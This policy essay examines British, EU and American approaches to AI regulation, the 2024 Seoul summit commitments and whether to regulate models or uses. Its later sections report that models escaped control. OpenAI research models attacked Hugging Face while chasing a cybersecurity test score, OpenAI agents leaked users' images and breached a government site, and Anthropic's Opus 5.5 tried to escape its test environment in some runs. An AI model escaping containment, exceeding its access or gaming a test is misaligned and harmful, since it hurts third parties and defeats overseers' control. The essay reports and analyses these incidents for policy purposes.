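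Ministers object to a law mainly because Britain could lose access to the best models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument to the BBC on 6 December. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials reportedly fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator.

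This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The EU has regulated the same companies since August 2025, and some models probably arrive there a few weeks late as a result. Britain is a smaller market and might do worse, but its access isn't secure now. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament in October 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the American government to "retain access" for the institute. The work succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. A country with a legal right to test models would still need good relations with Washington, but it wouldn't depend on them entirely.

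Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as the EU's law does for its own market. Byrne is right about products that companies sell, but Narayan pointed out in a speech that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, and Britain can do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek common safeguards first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and consider a domestic law afterwards.

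*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) also argues that institutions matter as much as laws. Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. It's a good example, but it works against him, because Britain now has the opposite problem, with over a hundred people who are in effect AI inspectors and no law for them to enforce.

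The minister's least convincing argument was that Britain has already banned superintelligence. At the Labour conference in September, he said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but this is not a ban, and the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

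Even a lawsuit has an uncertain outcome. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading case on the question. The copyright code that was supposed to bring some order to this area collapsed in 2024. A British ban on building dangerous models would not apply to those built in California.

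Ministers have not ruled out a law. Narayan said in the speech that they would "legislate wherever necessary", and in his written statement he said they were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is going through the House of Lords. One idea is to identify and report near misses involving AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the government has already tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is accurate, ministers were seeking a power in October similar to the one Reynolds rejected in December.

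### Washington's voluntary framework

The United States has moved toward more oversight of AI, contrary to its rhetoric. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, but in June 2026 he signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Events that month made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was in practice a licensing system.

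That conclusion seems fair. A company that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market will probably not treat a request for early access as optional. The arrangement is also more severe than anything Biden ordered, since his rules required companies to report but let them decide whether to release their models. But companies can't look up their duties in Washington as they can under the AI Act. In November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

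On the points in the table, the American approach in December 2026 is officially voluntary but partly compulsory in practice, because the Commerce Department can enforce it through export controls. Officials seem to have wide discretion over what triggers those controls. The entries for the EU and Britain have hardly changed, apart from the delay to the EU's high-risk rules.

### Does Hern's criticism hold up?

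Hern was right that "not yet" would mean a long wait. Nearly three years later, after a change of government, Britain has a better testing institute but still no binding rules for the companies the institute tests.

The government's warning about haste has also held up in part. The EU set a deadline for high-risk systems before anyone had written the standards, and then had to spend eight months passing a law to postpone it. But the delay is a poor argument against regulating a small number of advanced developers, which the British government said in 2024 it might eventually do. The EU's duties for those developers began on time. The postponed rules cover a long list of high-risk uses, most of which Britain never proposed to cover with a new law.

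Ministers' reasons have also changed. In 2024 they said it was too early to know what to require, an argument that weakens as the institute learns more. In 2026 they say that Britain would lose access if it passed a law and that one country cannot act alone, and waiting will solve neither problem. Hern's charge that the government is avoiding a choice fits the 2024 policy better than the present one. The government now seems to have chosen to rely on the goodwill of American companies and the American government in the hope of an international agreement.

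Waiting has risks too. Britain had no AI law for anyone to object to in June 2026, yet it still lost access to Anthropic's best models for almost three weeks because of a decision in Washington. Ministers could also test their fear of losing access with little risk by starting with a duty to report serious incidents. The EU already requires this of providers of the most capable models, so OpenAI and Google seem unlikely to leave Britain over a report they have to write for Brussels anyway.

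## Voluntary promises and the dispute over regulating models or uses

A government with no legal power over AI companies depends on their voluntary promises. The most detailed promises date from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which South Korea and Britain hosted six months after the first summit, at Bletchley Park. Hern attended the Seoul summit. In *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024), the 28 May edition of his Guardian series TechScape, he tried to work out what everyone had agreed and admitted that he was confused.

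### What the parties agreed in Seoul

Hern counted "no fewer than six" agreements and sorted them into two pledges from companies, three statements from governments and one plan from the AI safety institutes. There were only five, because he listed the Seoul Statement of Intent twice, once as the institutes' plan and once as a government statement.

| Agreement | Who made it | What they promised |
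|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | To publish a safety framework before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep within set limits |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 14 companies, six of them Korean | To manage risks internally, work on labelling AI content, invest, and widen access to AI |
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | To cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
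| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same leaders, in an annex to the Declaration | To encourage their safety institutes to share information and form a network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |

None of these promises was legally binding. Eight companies signed both industry pledges. Hern guessed that the second, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), was created because the first had included only two Korean companies, Samsung and Naver.

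Hern was too generous to the Statement of Intent when he called it "the one concrete plan of action" and wrote that it detailed how and when the institutes would work together. The text, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has no dates and lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. National leaders, rather than the institutes, agreed to it. In the Guardian's news report of 22 May, *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024), Hern wrote that regulators hoped the institutes could create a modern Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. That treaty set binding limits, but no government accepted any in Seoul.

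The companies' promises were more specific. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- say how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
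- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all

Suppose a company promises to stop if tests show that its model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon and no safeguard reliably prevents this. The company chose that threshold, and it can also run the tests and decide whether the safeguard is good enough.

### Hern's verdict and Bennett's objection

Hern called the agreements "toothless" and thought most of them were too vague for anyone to tell whether a signatory was trying to comply. The parties had also largely settled the texts before the delegates arrived, so the event felt to him like "a summit that could have been an email". He still thought it had been worth holding, because a deadline and a public stage gave everyone a reason to sign, and companies and governments that share a description of the problem can start the difficult technical conversations.

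Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Hern it was "problematic" that companies were deciding what is safe and what to do about it. In the Guardian's news report *First companies sign up to AI safety standards* (21 May 2024), she called for regulation, and for institutions that would draw the line on behalf of the people affected. She also objected that signatories could keep their training data secret. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, replied that an institute could look for risks in the model itself. The government also defended its light touch by saying it had attracted companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

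The group that shared this description was also fairly small. Hern reported that no Korean civil society organisations were present and that only the largest AI businesses had been invited.

### What the companies did next

Hern was a little too pessimistic about vagueness, because it is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Ten of the 16 had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

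This record weakens the argument for a light touch, because a promise that is easy to sign will attract companies that don't intend to do much about it. Zhipu signed, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, but METR lists no framework from any of them. Of the two Emirati signatories, only G42 published one.

The promise to stop has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so it's hard to distinguish a broken promise from an updated one. The institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, campaigns for much stricter rules, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges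 even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its outside graders share its worries. However, anyone can check the finding by comparing the old pledges with the new ones.

The best evidence for Hern's more hopeful view is that legislators copied the idea. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and signatories to the EU's code of practice make much the same commitment, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A company that ignores its own framework in California is now breaking the law. This answers Bennett's complaint about enforcement but not her complaint about who decides, because these laws still let companies write most of the framework.

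### Can the institutes do more than watch?

In another Guardian article about the summit, Hern worried that the institutes, which could only observe and report, might just watch harms happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, thought they could embarrass companies into fixing a model's problems by publishing unflattering results about it. Clark had an obvious interest in this view, since a company would rather risk embarrassment than a fine, but he also urged governments to give the institutes more money and technical staff.

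Embarrassing a company works best if an institute can test its models before release. Four developers agreed to such testing at Bletchley. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since improved, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it.

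The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, but its index is a fair test of Clark's theory because it ranks companies publicly. Five of the nine companies it graded in 2026 answered its questionnaire. Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first, and that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Mistral, which came last with an F, and xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh, did not answer. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models. Embarrassment seems to influence mainly companies that already want a reputation for safety.

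One member of the institutes' network, the EU's AI Office, did gain enforcement powers, which its British counterpart lacks. When the network began, the EU had suggested that the office would serve as its safety institute, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank. The office used its new powers after the attacks by AI models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the attacks, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

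### Motors and models

Hern found a deeper disagreement in Seoul about whether governments should regulate AI models at all or only what people do with them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led the Google Brain research team, compared AI to the electric motor. A motor can drive a lift or a lawnmower, each with different dangers. A regulator who insisted on making the motor itself safe could do little except require very small ones. Janil Puthucheary, a Singaporean minister, agreed that regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, such as health and aviation. Mistral made the same argument about the "engine", and Britain's white paper is based on a similar idea.

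There are good arguments for regulating uses. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and only the second use calls for a check on bias. Many harms also depend on who uses a system and on whom they use it, so testing the model alone would miss them. Bennett made a related point when she told Hern that safety isn't something "you can sufficiently test for in a lab".

Those who favour regulating models reply that some dangers lie in the model itself. A model that can help a novice make a weapon, or that tends to evade its developer's control, is dangerous wherever someone can run it. The ministers in Seoul accepted this when they recognised in their statement that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Singapore was among the countries that agreed to the statement.

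Ng meant the very small motor as a joke about bad regulation, but the EU's compute threshold is fairly similar, because it places extra duties on the developers of models trained with the most computing power.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2024, people who worried about models escaping control had mostly hypothetical examples, but now they have real ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the company's most serious case, the attack on Hugging Face, primarily to a research model used only internally. No customer was using the models involved. They were trying to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

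*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing a very large number of episodes of problematic behaviour. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. But OpenAI's agents did leak images from ChatGPT users and breach an Australian government website. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. That counts in favour of voluntary restraint, though the pause came after the damage, and OpenAI will decide for itself when to resume.

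Puthucheary's sector regulators could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because a health or aviation regulator has no authority over an experiment on a developer's own computers. The general law against hacking does apply to the result, and Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. But police investigate after a break-in, and hacking laws usually require that a person intended it, which apparently nobody at OpenAI did.

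Laws about models have not done much better. The AI Act exempts research and pre-release testing, which makes its reach uncertain. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident but filed no formal report on a later one, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

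The American state laws have a different gap. According to Booth, California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed. Booth also found that no law governed the security of models that companies run internally.

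The unenforceable Seoul promises did not prevent the attack, but on paper they covered more of this than the binding laws did. They apply to development as well as release, and they mention risks during training.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that governments should regulate how companies conduct their experiments, because the testing procedures were unsafe before any outsider had access to the models. This proposal doesn't fully match either side's position in the Seoul argument. Ng could accept it and keep his comparison, since a factory that tests motors has to bolt them down first. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment still had a limited connection to other systems, so the danger came from both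 the model and the way OpenAI had set up the test.

### What each side would need to show

People who want to regulate only uses would need to show that lawsuits and hacking laws make developers contain their experiments before someone gets hurt. It would be good evidence if companies tightened their tests because insurers or injured parties demanded it. OpenAI's pause doesn't quite qualify, since it followed weeks of bad publicity and regulators were already asking questions. Supporters of regulating only uses would also need to say who is responsible when a model does damage that no user asked for. If they say the developer is, they have accepted a rule about developers, and the remaining question is whether it should apply before the damage or only afterwards.

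Regulating models would require a better way to recognise dangerous ones in advance than counting calculations. There has been some progress. According to Mills, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would include 3,000 attempts. This tendency can be measured and does not depend on any customer's purpose, but nobody has established what rate would be acceptable.

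They would also have to show that legal duties would have changed what happened. OpenAI had already published a safety framework of the kind that California now requires, and its models escaped anyway. A rule about how securely companies must run their tests, checked by inspectors, seems more likely to have helped. It would have to apply before release without burdening every university laboratory. The compute threshold is quite useful for this, because very few organisations can afford to train a model above it.
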